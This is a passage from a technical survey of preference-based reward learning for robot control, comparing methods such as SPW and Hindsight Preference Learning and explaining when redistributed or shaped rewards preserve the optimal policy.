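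Results from Choi and colleagues also suggest that the plain model keeps benefiting from training for a long time. They trained it on 500 labels for 300 epochs (passes through the labels), and then tried 5,000 epochs. Their batch size of 512 was large enough to hold every label, so each epoch was a single update. The longer training raised the policies' success rate from 10% to 32% on closing a box and from 51% to 76% on pulling a lever. The average over eight tasks rose from 40% to 57%. These figures measure policies, so they do not show whether the rewards became less flat.

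The flatness has better explanations. Neighbouring steps nearly always occur in the same labelled segments, so the labels hardly distinguish between them. Small differences per step are also enough to fit a label. In a segment of 25 steps, an average lead of 0.2 per step adds up to 5, which is enough for the model to give the preferred segment a probability of 99.3%. On this point, Gao and colleagues are right that fitting the labels does little to push the plain model's rewards further apart.

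SPW favours some steps over others and, because its weights add up to 1, replaces the sum of rewards with a weighted average. An average lead of 0.2 then gives a probability of only 55%, and the push is still 0.45. If the network limits each reward to between −1 and 1, as in Choi and colleagues' experiments, the lead cannot exceed 2 and the push cannot fall below 0.12, before it is multiplied by the weight. Rewards would therefore tend to spread out even if all the weights were equal, so the demonstration may explain only part of the extra variation in SPW's rewards.

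### Results with one demonstration and 100 or 200 labels

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight MetaWorld tasks. The data was experience stored from agents that were still learning, and each task had one expert demonstration. They trained all policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns from a fixed dataset.

They compared SPW with five methods that use preferences alone: the plain model; Preference Transformer; OPRL, which trains several reward models and asks for labels where they disagree; IPL, which learns a policy without a separate reward model; and LiRE, by Choi and colleagues. LiRE compares each new segment with several earlier ones to place it in a ranked list, and can then train on every pair in the list. It also replaces the exponentials in the preference model with the plain scores. The table gives average success rates in percent over five runs for SPW, LiRE and the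 plain model.

| Task | Plain, 100 labels | LiRE, 100 | SPW, 100 | Plain, 200 labels | LiRE, 200 | SPW, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug a peg | 33 | 35 | 45 | 28 | 40 | 63 |
| Close a box | 2 | 17 | 47 | 2 | 26 | 41 |
| Sweep | 40 | 46 | 50 | 23 | 28 | 75 |
| Sweep into a hole | 32 | 55 | 58 | 25 | 56 | 48 or 64 |
| Pull a handle | 30 | 61 | 50 | 27 | 65 | 59 |
| Turn a dial | 34 | 45 | 46 | 44 | 50 | 48 |
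| Open a drawer | 93 | 80 | 99 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Pull a lever | 98 | 95 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| **Average** | 45 | 54 | 62 | 42 | 56 | 67 or 69 |

The paper gives two figures for SPW with 200 labels on the task of sweeping into a hole, 48.4% in one table and 64.4% in another. LiRE scored 56.0%, so SPW did better only if the 64.4% figure is right.

SPW improved on the plain model in nearly every case, most of all on closing a box. LiRE was better than SPW at pulling a handle with either number of labels and at turning a dial with 200. OPRL was ahead by 0.4 points on pulling a lever with 100 labels. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 points for SPW on most of the harder tasks, so leads of a few points mean little. The gains on closing a box and, with 200 labels, on sweeping are too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

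SPW's ranking against LiRE is less certain than it appears in the table. Choi and colleagues themselves report that LiRE, with 200 labels, has success rates of 60% on closing a box, 81% on turning a dial and 77% on sweeping. All three are higher than SPW's, although the two groups used the same datasets and the same algorithm for training policies. Their figures for LiRE on pulling a lever and sweeping into a hole are lower than those in the table. The comparison evidently depends on how each group implemented LiRE and chose its settings.

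The room for improvement also differs by task. Choi and colleagues found that IQL with the true reward reached 93% on closing a box, about twice SPW's rate, but 98% on pulling a lever, which SPW matched. On sweeping into a hole, a reward of zero everywhere gave 25%, the same as the plain model with 200 labels in Gao and colleagues' test.

### What the demonstration contributes

SPW uses an expert demonstration, which the five preference-only methods lack, so Gao and colleagues also compared it with methods that use the same demonstration. Copying the demonstrated actions reached 72% on opening a drawer but less than 30% on the other tasks with legible comparisons, including 18% on closing a box. Another baseline, which used closeness to the demonstration directly as the reward, reached 54% on sweeping, better than SPW with 100 labels, but almost never closed the box, opened the drawer or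 pulled the lever. Closeness to a single demonstration is therefore a poor reward on most of these tasks, even though it can help a model interpret preference labels.

Three further baselines combined the demonstration with labels. Training the policy to imitate the demonstration before preference learning performed about as well as the plain model. Training the reward model first on closeness to the demonstration did much worse, scoring 0% on sweeping with 100 labels. The strongest of the three, based on the earlier method D-REX, added artificial comparisons between expert and ordinary behaviour to the training data. With 100 labels, it beat SPW by 68% to 50% on sweeping and by 0.4 points on sweeping into a hole. With 200 labels, SPW was ahead on both.

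Another test used SPW's weights as Verma and Metcalf use attention. Each step's weight set its share of the predicted return, and an extra loss trained the step's reward to match that share. With 200 labels, this version reached 37% on sweeping, 33% on pulling a handle and 38% on turning a dial, compared with 75%, 59% and 48% for SPW. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss. The result may also depend on the extra loss's coefficient, which Verma and Metcalf adjusted to the tasks. Because both versions use the same weights, the test doesn't show whether a demonstration identifies important steps better than attention does.

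Gao and colleagues also varied the softmax temperature, using 200 labels. Of the values they tried, 0.7 worked best, and an infinite temperature did clearly worse. An infinite temperature makes the weights equal, and they describe that setting as identical to the plain model. With the softmax as written, however, each weight in a 25-step segment would be 1/25, so the model would average the rewards, whereas the plain model adds them. The test separates the effect of the demonstration from the effect of averaging only if they ran the averaging version and did not substitute the plain model.

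Combining SPW with OPRL improved on the plain model in all three tasks tested, but did only about as well as SPW alone on the box-closing task. Combining SPW with LiRE did worse than either method alone. Gao and colleagues attribute this to LiRE's preference model, which they say lets the weighted scores differ too much.

### How closely the learned reward matches the true one

To test how well each model recovered the true rewards, Gao and colleagues compared the distributions of true and learned rewards in the task of unplugging a peg. More than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. SPW also gave most steps a low reward and a few a high one, while the plain model put most steps between 0.4 and 0.5. The KL divergence between the true and learned distributions, a measure of how much they differ, was 0.48 for SPW and 4.46 for the plain model.

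This comparison does not account for which step received which reward. Shuffling SPW's rewards at random among the steps would leave the divergence at 0.48 but make the reward useless for training. Plots of individual segments from two other tasks are more informative. In these, SPW's rewards rose and fell with the true reward while the plain model's stayed almost flat, though the plots cover only a few segments.

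The researchers also collected 200 labels from experienced human annotators on each of two tasks. SPW closed a box in 56% of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 70%. Preference Transformer reached 19% and 39%, and the D-REX baseline 2% and 40%. Gao and colleagues suggest that a few key states drive human preferences and that SPW finds them. The comparison did not include the plain model, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

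Uneven weights should matter most when a segment contains both good and bad steps. Taranovic and colleagues, who weight every action in a segment equally when they train a policy, acknowledge that finer weights would be preferable in that case. In their data, each segment came from a single policy of roughly constant skill. With 500 labels, weighting actions by the whole segment's score gave a success rate of 78%, while using the learned score of each step gave 63% to 67%. Their scores came from an unweighted preference model, so the result shows how much relying on badly divided credit lowers success, but not how much of that loss SPW's weights would recover.

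### When the labels and the model use different weights

Weights inside the preference model can distort the learned reward, depending on how the person judged the segments. Suppose gripping a handle and holding a drawer open each have a true reward of 1, and all other states have a reward of 0. Gripping always has a weight of 0.9, and holding the drawer open always has a weight of 0.1. The person might judge segments by the plain sum of the true rewards or by the weighted sum, and the model might use either kind of sum. Given enough noisy comparisons, the model learns rewards that reproduce the scores the person used. The table shows these rewards, with the other states kept at zero.

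| Labels come from | Model uses | Learned reward for gripping | Learned reward for holding open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | Weighted sum | 1 | 1 |
| Plain sum | Weighted sum | 1.11 | 10 |
| Weighted sum | Plain sum | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When the model's weights match the person's, the model recovers the true reward. In the third row, holding the drawer open for one more step raises the person's score by 1. The model multiplies that step's reward by 0.1, so the reward has to be 10 to match. Gripping has a weight of 0.9, so its reward only has to be $1/0.9 = 1.11$. The learned reward for holding the drawer open is therefore nine times the reward for gripping, although the two states are equally good. In the fourth row, the model has no weights, so the learned reward includes the person's weights.

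More generally, let $v(x)$ be the person's weight for a state-action pair $x$ and $w(x)$ the model's. The model fits the labels when $w(x)\,\hat r(x) = v(x)\,r(x)$, so

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{v(x)}{w(x)}\,r(x).$$

Weight and reward affect the labels only through their product. A person who values holding the drawer open but pays little attention to it will give the same labels as someone who pays full attention to it but values it only slightly. No number of these comparisons can distinguish the two, so the weights have to come from an assumption or from other data.

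The third row may describe SPW's main experiments. Choi and colleagues use a synthetic labeller that compares the plain sums of the true reward over 25 steps and records a tie if they differ by less than 12.5. If Gao and colleagues used the same labeller, they fitted a weighted model to plain-sum labels. One would then expect SPW to undervalue expert-like states, but in the peg task it gave high rewards somewhat more often than the true reward does.

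The small number of labels could explain this. In a single comparison, the preferred segment might contain one step of gripping and one of holding the drawer open, while the rejected segment contains neither. If the model trains on this comparison alone and all rewards start at zero, every update raises the reward for gripping nine times as much as the reward for holding, so it stays nine times as large. The opposite result in the table appears only when other comparisons contrast the two states with each other. With few labels, the weights act as a prior in favour of heavily weighted steps, and as labels accumulate, the model has to compensate for the weights. Gao and colleagues stopped at 200 labels, so their results do not show whether the weights become harmful with more.

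In SPW, a step's weight also depends on the rest of its segment, so no fixed reward for each state can cancel the weights exactly. Suppose expert-like steps have a reward of 1 and 7.4 times the weight of the other steps, which have a reward of 0. A 25-step segment with 5 expert-like steps scores 0.65 and one with 20 scores 0.97, whereas their unweighted rewards sum to 5 and 20. The scores still rank the segments correctly, but they poorly reflect how long the robot stays in a good state.

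### Where the weights come from

Weights taken from a demonstration reflect the demonstrator's habits as well as the skill. If the expert happens to raise the arm high before reaching for the handle, steps with a raised arm get large weights in every segment, whether or not raising the arm helps. Steps on a shorter, lower route get small weights, so labels that favour that route have little effect on its reward at first. This is more likely with a single demonstration, which doesn't show which of the expert's movements the task requires. More demonstrations would help if they differed in the incidental steps.

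The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues needs no demonstrations because it learns its importance weights and rewards together from the preference labels. But its reward is no longer Markovian, and policy training does not use the weights.

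## Rewards conditioned on the future, then averaged

Importance weights change how much a step counts within its segment. A step can also get too much credit because of luck, when a bad decision happens to turn out well and the person prefers the segment containing it. Gao and colleagues (2024) proposed Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL) to correct this. HPL learns a reward for each step given what happened next, then averages that reward over what could have happened next. It works quite differently from Hindsight PRIOR, despite the similar name.

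### How a lucky gamble gets too much credit

Gao and colleagues adapted an example from *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) in which an agent can gamble or play safe. Gambling leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while playing safe always leads to a neutral state worth 0. If the good state is worth 1 and the bad state is worth −1, gambling has an expected return of $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so the agent should play safe.

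The data consist of four comparisons, all labelled correctly. A winning gamble beats playing safe in two of them and beats a losing gamble in the third. In the fourth, playing safe beats a losing gamble.

Suppose we fit the ordinary preference model to these labels, using a table of rewards that starts at zero. Each comparison then pushes rewards up or down by 0.5. Gambling is pushed up twice and down once, and the comparison between two gambles cancels out, so its net change is +0.5. Playing safe gets −0.5. The model therefore ranks the worse action higher, because the gamble shares the credit for the good state that followed it. If training continues in small steps, the gap between the rewards for the good and bad states keeps growing, but the reward for gambling stays about 0.2 above the reward for playing safe.

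The ordinary model's error also depends on the labelled gambles being luckier than usual, which can easily happen with few labels. Three of the five gambles in the labelled segments win, compared with one in ten in the environment. If ten comparisons between gambling and playing safe matched the true proportions, they would contain one win and nine losses, and the first update would push gambling down by $(9-1)\times 0.5 = 4$.

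Gao and colleagues trained neural networks on the four comparisons with 500 random seeds. The ordinary model predicted every label correctly but gave gambling the higher reward in almost half of the runs. The result may have varied because the gap was only 0.2, which a network's random starting values can easily outweigh. HPL consistently gave playing safe the higher reward. The researchers acknowledge that an agent trained on the ordinary model's rewards might still learn to play safe, since it also encounters the low reward of the bad state.

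### Learning the reward, then averaging it

HPL replaces the Markovian reward inside the Bradley-Terry model with one that also depends on the next $k$ steps of the segment. The score of segment $A$ becomes

$$\hat R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t \mid \text{steps } t \text{ to } t+k).$$

The steps of a segment still share the credit equally, but a winning gamble and a losing gamble now have separate rewards, so a label about one no longer changes the other's reward. After training, HPL averages these rewards, weighting each by the probability of its future. The table shows the first update in the example, with a step size of 1.

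| Reward | Ordinary model | HPL |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, given a win | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gamble, given a loss | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Gamble, averaged with 10% wins | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Play safe | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The average for gambling is $0.1\times 1.5 + 0.9\times(-1) = -0.75$, which puts it below playing safe.

A real task has too many possible futures for a table, so HPL compresses them with a variational autoencoder. This consists of three networks that train together. The encoder reads a step and what followed it, and produces a short code $z$. The decoder reconstructs the following states and actions from the code and the current step. The third network, called the prior, sees only the current state and action and predicts which codes are likely. Training minimises

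$$-\log p(\text{future}\mid s,a,z) + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid s,a,\text{future})\,\|\,f(z\mid s,a)\big],$$

averaged over the data and the encoder's codes. Here $p$ is the decoder, $q$ the encoder and $f$ the prior. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the encoder's codes close to those the prior predicts. None of this requires preference labels, so the autoencoder can train on the much larger unlabelled dataset.

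The reward model then trains on the labelled segments, using the encoder's codes in place of the futures. To compute the final reward for a state and action, HPL draws $N = 20$ codes from the prior and averages:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r(s,a,z_i), \qquad z_i \sim f(z\mid s,a).$$

The result depends only on the current state and action, so any standard algorithm can train a policy on it.

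The average is not an estimate of the step's true reward. In the example, the payoffs belong to the good and bad states, so gambling and playing safe both have a true reward of 0. Suppose HPL learns scores equal to the true returns and divides each equally between the action and the state that follows. Gambling then gets 0.5 given a win and −0.5 given a loss, which averages to −0.4, half of its expected return. Like RUDDER, HPL moves part of the expected outcome to an earlier step, so the agent gets a negative reward when it gambles, before it reaches the good or bad state.

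### What the averaging needs

The prior has to estimate the probabilities of futures accurately. After the first update in the table, gambling would come out ahead again if the estimated chance of winning were above 20%. Gao and colleagues checked the prior by simulating futures from one state and action, and found that more probable futures tended to have more probable codes. This is evidence that the prior ranks futures correctly, but averaging also requires the probabilities themselves to be accurate. Sampling adds some noise too, since 20 draws miss a 10% outcome about 12% of the time.

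The codes also have to contain the outcome. With the default of $k = 5$, they cover only the next five steps, so HPL can't correct for luck that becomes visible later. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a similar failure of an older method, hindsight credit assignment, in a task where the agent first chooses between a branch that rewards skill and one that rewards luck. The method fails because both branches end with the same observation.

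Researchers disagree about what such codes should contain. Yang and colleagues train a policy to imitate the actions that preceded a chosen future, and remove environmental chance from the code. Otherwise, the policy might choose a 1% chance of a reward of 100 over a guaranteed 10 because the data include a win. HPL's code must include chance, because otherwise the reward model couldn't distinguish a winning gamble from a losing one. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) also uses future information to separate skill from luck, but prevents that information from revealing the agent's own actions.

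Because HPL's codes include the agent's later actions, the averaged reward depends on the policy that collected the data. Suppose that policy pulls one time in five after gripping a drawer handle, and that a grip is worth 1 if a pull follows and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.2, although the grip would be worth 1 for a policy that always pulls. The average can also be too high. If expert drivers recover from every skid, their data makes skidding look harmless, even though it would be dangerous for a policy that can't recover. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) identifies a related problem in another kind of preference learning, where the learner attributes differences in outcomes to chance when they came from different policies.

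More unlabelled data from the same policy would improve the estimated probabilities but would not remove this dependence, because the data would have to include behaviour like that of the policy being trained. The labelled segments also have to cover the important futures. The prior can predict that a loss is likely, but the reward model can learn that a loss is bad only from labels.

### Probabilities without payoffs

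Even with correct probabilities, HPL can favour the wrong choice if the labels don't reflect how large the gains and losses are. If a win in the example gave a reward of 100 instead of 1, gambling would be worth 9.1 on average, but the four labels would be the same and HPL would still favour playing safe.

Knox and colleagues prove a general version of this point. In their example, a risky action has a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of winning some positive amount, while the safe action yields 0. The risk is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. But people who always prefer the segment with the higher return rank a win above safety and safety above a loss whether the win is 9 or 11, so even infinitely many of their labels could not show whether the risk is worth taking. The Bradley-Terry model can recover the sizes of the rewards if people make more mistakes when returns are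 close, but that takes many comparisons.

Averaging by probability also assumes that people would accept any gamble with a positive expected return. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would refuse an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated users who compared a robot's possible actions among pedestrians, with 50 random outcomes for each action. When the users were risk-sensitive, a learner that assumed simple averaging chose worse actions than one that modelled their attitude to risk, but it did better when the users averaged. The study is preliminary and used only simulated users. They compared whole distributions of outcomes, whereas people who label segments see single outcomes.

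Another option is to ask people to judge decisions instead of outcomes, so that luck affects the labels less. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether training people or rewording the question could make their labels follow a chosen rule. Training people to judge how far a segment departs from the best decisions worked in a grid-world task with no randomness, but the effect did not carry over to a second task. Changing only the question had a significant effect for some rules and settings but not others.

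### Results on robot tasks

Gao and colleagues tested HPL on fixed datasets from simulated robots. The Hopper and Walker datasets come with human labels on segments of 100 steps. "Medium-replay" data contain everything an agent collected until it reached moderate skill, while "medium-expert" data mix moderate and expert behaviour. The pen task, in which a robot hand rotates a pen, also has human labels. The four MetaWorld tasks used 500 synthetic labels based on summed true rewards. All methods in the table trained policies with IQL, and scores are averaged over five seeds. In the first six rows, a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The last four rows show success rates in percent.

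| Task | Labels | Ordinary model | Preference Transformer | IPL | HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 human | 64 | 77 | 56 | 83 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 human | 86 | 79 | 68 | 104 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 human | 70 | 64 | 42 | 64 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 human | 91 | 102 | 106 | 109 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | human | 14 | 11 | 12 | 71 |
| Pen, cloned demonstrations | human | 14 | 12 | 12 | 33 |
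| Open a drawer | 500 synthetic | 92 | 39 | 54 | 95 |
| Press a button | 500 synthetic | 61 | 38 | 58 | 70 |
| Slide a plate | 500 synthetic | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 |
| Sweep into a hole | 500 synthetic | 31 | 22 | 14 | 37 |

HPL scored highest on nine of the ten tasks. Its lead over the ordinary model in MetaWorld was only 3 to 9 points, with standard deviations of 4 to 14. The largest gain was on the pen task with human demonstrations, but with cloned demonstrations, imitating the preferred segments scored 31, almost as much as HPL. Every method scored below 5 on a further task, hammering a nail.

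Implementation details also mattered a great deal. On Hopper with medium-replay data, the ordinary model scored 64 in this study but 12 in an earlier one by Kim and colleagues. For Hopper and Walker, Gao and colleagues kept all the learned rewards at or above zero, because performance otherwise dropped sharply in some tasks. They suspect that negative rewards, which can occur because the zero point is arbitrary, encouraged agents to end episodes early.

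HPL again had the highest average in each group of tasks when policies were trained with a second algorithm, AWAC. It averaged 90 on Hopper and Walker, compared with 64 for the ordinary model and 79 for Preference Transformer. On MetaWorld, it averaged 64% to the ordinary model's 55%, although the ordinary model did better at pressing a button.

Another experiment combined labelled and unlabelled data of different quality, such as labels from medium-expert data with a policy trained on medium data. HPL outperformed the other methods in most of the six combinations for Hopper and Walker, and it learned faster. This fits the idea that averaging adapts the rewards to the policy's training data. However, because the policy learned from those same data, the test doesn't show how well the rewards would suit a policy that behaves very differently.

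The researchers also varied parts of the method on MetaWorld:

- **Length of the future.** At $k = 0$, the method should reduce to the ordinary model. Performance generally improved as $k$ increased, then fluctuated or declined, probably because the autoencoder represents long futures poorly.
- **Amount of data.** HPL beat the ordinary model in almost every test with 10% to 100% of the unlabelled data and with up to 1,000 labels.
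- **Averaging several models.** Averaging 5 or 20 ordinary reward models with different starting values did not match HPL, so its advantage does not come merely from averaging many predictions.

These benchmarks contain little of the luck that motivated the method. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, note that standard tasks for learning from fixed datasets, including MuJoCo locomotion, are deterministic or nearly so. Different futures after the same state and action must therefore come mostly from different later actions. The gains on Hopper and Walker probably come more from information about those actions in the unlabelled data, or from the earlier reward that averaging provides, than from correcting for chance in the environment. Only the gambling example tests that correction directly, and it is also the only experiment that compares learned rewards for individual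 actions.

### Luck and importance are different problems

Averaging over futures compares different outcomes of the same step, while importance weights compare different steps of the same segment. In the gambling example, the choice to gamble is clearly important, but giving it a large weight would make the error worse. With a weight of 0.9 on the choice and 0.1 on the state that follows, the first update gives gambling 0.45 and the good state 0.15, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 without weights.

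Averaging does little to find important steps. If every state and action has only one possible future, there is nothing to average, and the conditional reward adds no information to an ordinary one. HPL then can't separate a grip from a pull that always follows it, just as the ordinary model can't. The weights that Gao and colleagues derive from a demonstration in their 2025 paper could favour the step closer to the expert's behaviour, but they don't measure how often that step succeeds.

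## When a redistributed reward keeps the best policy and when it changes it

Attention shares, importance weights and averages over possible futures all change which timesteps earn reward, so they can also change which behaviour earns the most in total. RUDDER prevents this by making the redistributed rewards add up to each episode's true return, but preference labels don't provide that return.

### Conditions for an unchanged best policy

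Consider an agent that walks along a corridor, through a doorway and on to a goal. Reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, and every other step is worth 0. A redistribution rule gives 0.7 of the reward to the doorway, which leaves 0.3 for the goal. The best policy is certain to stay the same if three conditions hold:

- The redistributed rewards add up to the true return on every episode the agent could produce, including episodes that nobody has observed.
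- The discount factor is 1.
- Each reward may depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far.

The last condition makes it possible to meet the first. A rule that keeps track of the episode can give a reward of 0.7 when the agent first reaches the doorway, nothing while it waits there, and −0.7 at the end if it never reached the goal. An agent that waits until time runs out then receives a total of $0.7 - 0.7 = 0$, which is its true return.

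With discounting, the later penalty no longer fully cancels the earlier reward. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the penalty arrives ten steps after the reward, waiting is worth $0.7 - 0.7\times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.067$. When a locked gate blocks the goal, the agent would therefore wait in the doorway instead of picking up a coin worth 0.05.

The conditions are stricter than necessary. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the best policies also stay the same if the same strictly increasing function transforms every policy's expected return, as when all rewards are doubled. But transforming the returns of single episodes can change which policy is best. For example, a certain return of 2 is better than an even chance of 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. Squaring the returns makes the gamble better, because its average becomes 4.5 while the certain return becomes 4.

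### A reward for standing still

A Markovian reward model can't take into account whether the agent has already been rewarded for reaching the doorway. Suppose its reward depends only on the agent's position, with 0.7 for each timestep in the doorway and 0.3 at the goal. In the data, every successful agent walked straight through the doorway, and no unsuccessful agent reached it. The learned rewards then add up to 1 in every observed success and 0 in every observed failure, as they should.

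An agent trained on this reward can still learn to wait in the doorway instead of stepping to the goal. If it waits there for the last ten steps of the episode, it receives a total reward of 7, although its true return is 0. Even on the last step, it does better by waiting, which gives 0.7, than by stepping to the goal, which gives 0.3.

Giving the doorway a smaller share hardly helps. Suppose the doorway pays $x$ per step, the goal pays $1-x$, and episodes have no time limit. From the doorway, the agent can leave for $1-x$ or wait forever for $x/(1-\gamma)$. Waiting is better whenever

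$$x > \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a share of 1% for the doorway is enough.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

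### Potential shaping takes the payment back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without creating such loops. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following amount to the true reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let the potential be 0.7 in the doorway and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. Entering the doorway gives a reward of 0.7, waiting gives 0, and leaving gives $-0.7$, so the step to the goal gives $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. An agent that walks straight through receives 0.7 and 0.3, as it does under the position-based reward. The two rewards differ only for behaviour that the data did not contain.

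| Behaviour | True return | Position-based reward | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spend ten steps in the doorway until time runs out | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Spend nine steps in the doorway, then step to the goal | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Enter the doorway and step back out, five times | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

To see why this always works, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

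$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which no action can change. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds with discounting, because the factor $\gamma$ in $F$ ensures that the intermediate potentials still cancel.

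Without discounting, Klassen requires a final state with zero potential that the agent always reaches, cannot leave and earns nothing in. So if time runs out while the agent is in the doorway, that has to count as leaving the doorway. Otherwise the agent keeps the 0.7 it gained there.

Klassen works through a simplified version of the bicycle problem, in which every step has a reward of −1 and each step forward adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn $(-1+3)+(-1)=1$, so the agent can keep increasing its total reward by riding back and forth. If the bonus comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back subtracts an extra 3. The loop then earns −2, the same as it would without the bonus.

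Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, though not necessarily in every environment. For example, the position-based reward would be harmless if a conveyor belt carried the agent through the doorway so that it could neither wait nor turn back.

Skalse and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that depend on a single transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state. If two such rewards give the same return on every possible episode, they differ only by potential shaping, except on transitions the agent can never reach. Such a reward can therefore match the true return on every episode only if it is the true reward plus potential shaping.

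A reward $r(s,a)$ does not depend on the next state, but it can include the average of $F$ over the possible next states. The returns then match on average instead of in every episode. Skalse and colleagues show that this averaging leaves every policy's Q-values unchanged, so the best policies stay the same. A reward can therefore be Markovian without being harmful. The position-based reward is harmful because it rewards the agent for being in the doorway instead of for entering it, and never subtracts that reward later.

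Potential shaping keeps the best policy, but it may not speed up learning much. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential shaping makes the same updates as an agent whose initial Q-value estimates include the potential. The potential acts as a first guess at the value of each state. A perfect guess would make learning easy, but the agent would have to unlearn a poor one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in learning speed on a humanoid robot, although the results were less sensitive to the scale of the added rewards than with ordinary shaping. In preference learning, a guess about which steps matter could be added to the learned reward as a potential. This would preserve the policies that are best under the learned reward, even if that reward was wrong.

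### What goes wrong with segment labels

Hindsight PRIOR divides a predicted return, which may be wrong. If the model predicts 7 for a segment of waiting, the shares still add up to 7, so the error remains. RUDDER would correct it with −7 at the end of the episode, but that requires knowing that the true return was 0. Attention targets within a segment all have the same sign, so they can't give 0.7 for entering the doorway and subtract it later in the same segment.

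Segments are also only parts of episodes. A segment that ends in the doorway includes the 0.7 but not the goal, so its redistributed return is 0.7 and its true return is 0. If the two had to match on every segment, the rule could move hardly any reward. When a window of $H$ steps slides forward by one step, it loses step $t$ and gains step $t+H$. For the redistributed and true sums to match in both positions, the rule must add the same amount at step $t+H$ as at step $t$. Moving 0.7 from the goal to a doorway that the agent visits once violates this requirement. If segments could be a single step long, the rule could not move any reward.

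Fitting a Markovian reward can change the best policy even when the redistribution is correct. Suppose the data contain one direct success and one episode with ten steps of waiting, and the targets come from the rule that keeps track of the episode. The doorway's targets are 0.7 in the success and 0.7, eight zeros and −0.7 in the other episode. A position-based reward fitted by least squares averages these 11 numbers to 0.064. Waiting for ten steps then earns 0.64, while success earns only $0.064 + 0.3 \approx 0.36$, although the targets added up to the true return in both episodes. Success earns more only if the data contain more than two episodes of waiting for each success. A reward that also depends on the action could distinguish entering from waiting if the data include both.

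### Which comparisons can expose a redistribution

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward can't be detected even with unlimited comparisons. The table excludes rewards for transitions that can't occur in the compared behaviour.

| Comparisons | Changes that remain hidden |
|---|---|
| Whole episodes, with Bradley-Terry noise | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential |
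| Whole episodes, without errors | The same shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and possibly other changes |
| Random mixtures of whole episodes, without errors | The same shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Fragments of any length, with Bradley-Terry noise | None |
| Fragments of any length, without errors | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and, in some environments, other changes that keep single-step rewards in the same order and leave zero at zero |

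Without discounting, potential shaping adds $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$ to the return of any stretch of behaviour. For whole episodes that begin at the same potential and end at zero, this amount cancels when they are compared. Fragments can begin and end anywhere, so it may not cancel between them. For example, a fragment that moves from the corridor into the doorway gains 0.7 over one that stays in the corridor, although both have a true return of 0. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model would choose each of them half the time, but applying the model to the shaped reward gives the first a 67% chance of being chosen.

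Labels on fragments can therefore contradict even a harmless redistribution, but they reveal the harmful one, the position-based reward, much faster if the fragments show the relevant behaviour. When ten steps of waiting in the doorway are compared with ten steps in the corridor, the position-based reward predicts a 99.9% preference for waiting, although the true returns are equal. A few labels would show that this prediction is wrong, whereas it takes about 35 comparisons to distinguish 67% from 50%. Comparisons of whole episodes would also reveal the problem with the position-based reward, because it differs from the true reward by more than potential shaping.

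These theorems assume unlimited data and a labeller who follows the model exactly. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length. Real labels may also depend on how close a segment comes to optimal decision-making, as in the delivery task of Knox and colleagues. Someone judging this way might prefer the segment that enters the doorway because it makes progress towards the goal. Such labels would support a reward for entering, but not for waiting.

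### Correcting the reward with new labels

When labelling continues during training, the agent's mistakes provide new data for the learned reward. An agent that has learned to wait in the doorway produces clips of waiting, and the person can reject them. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

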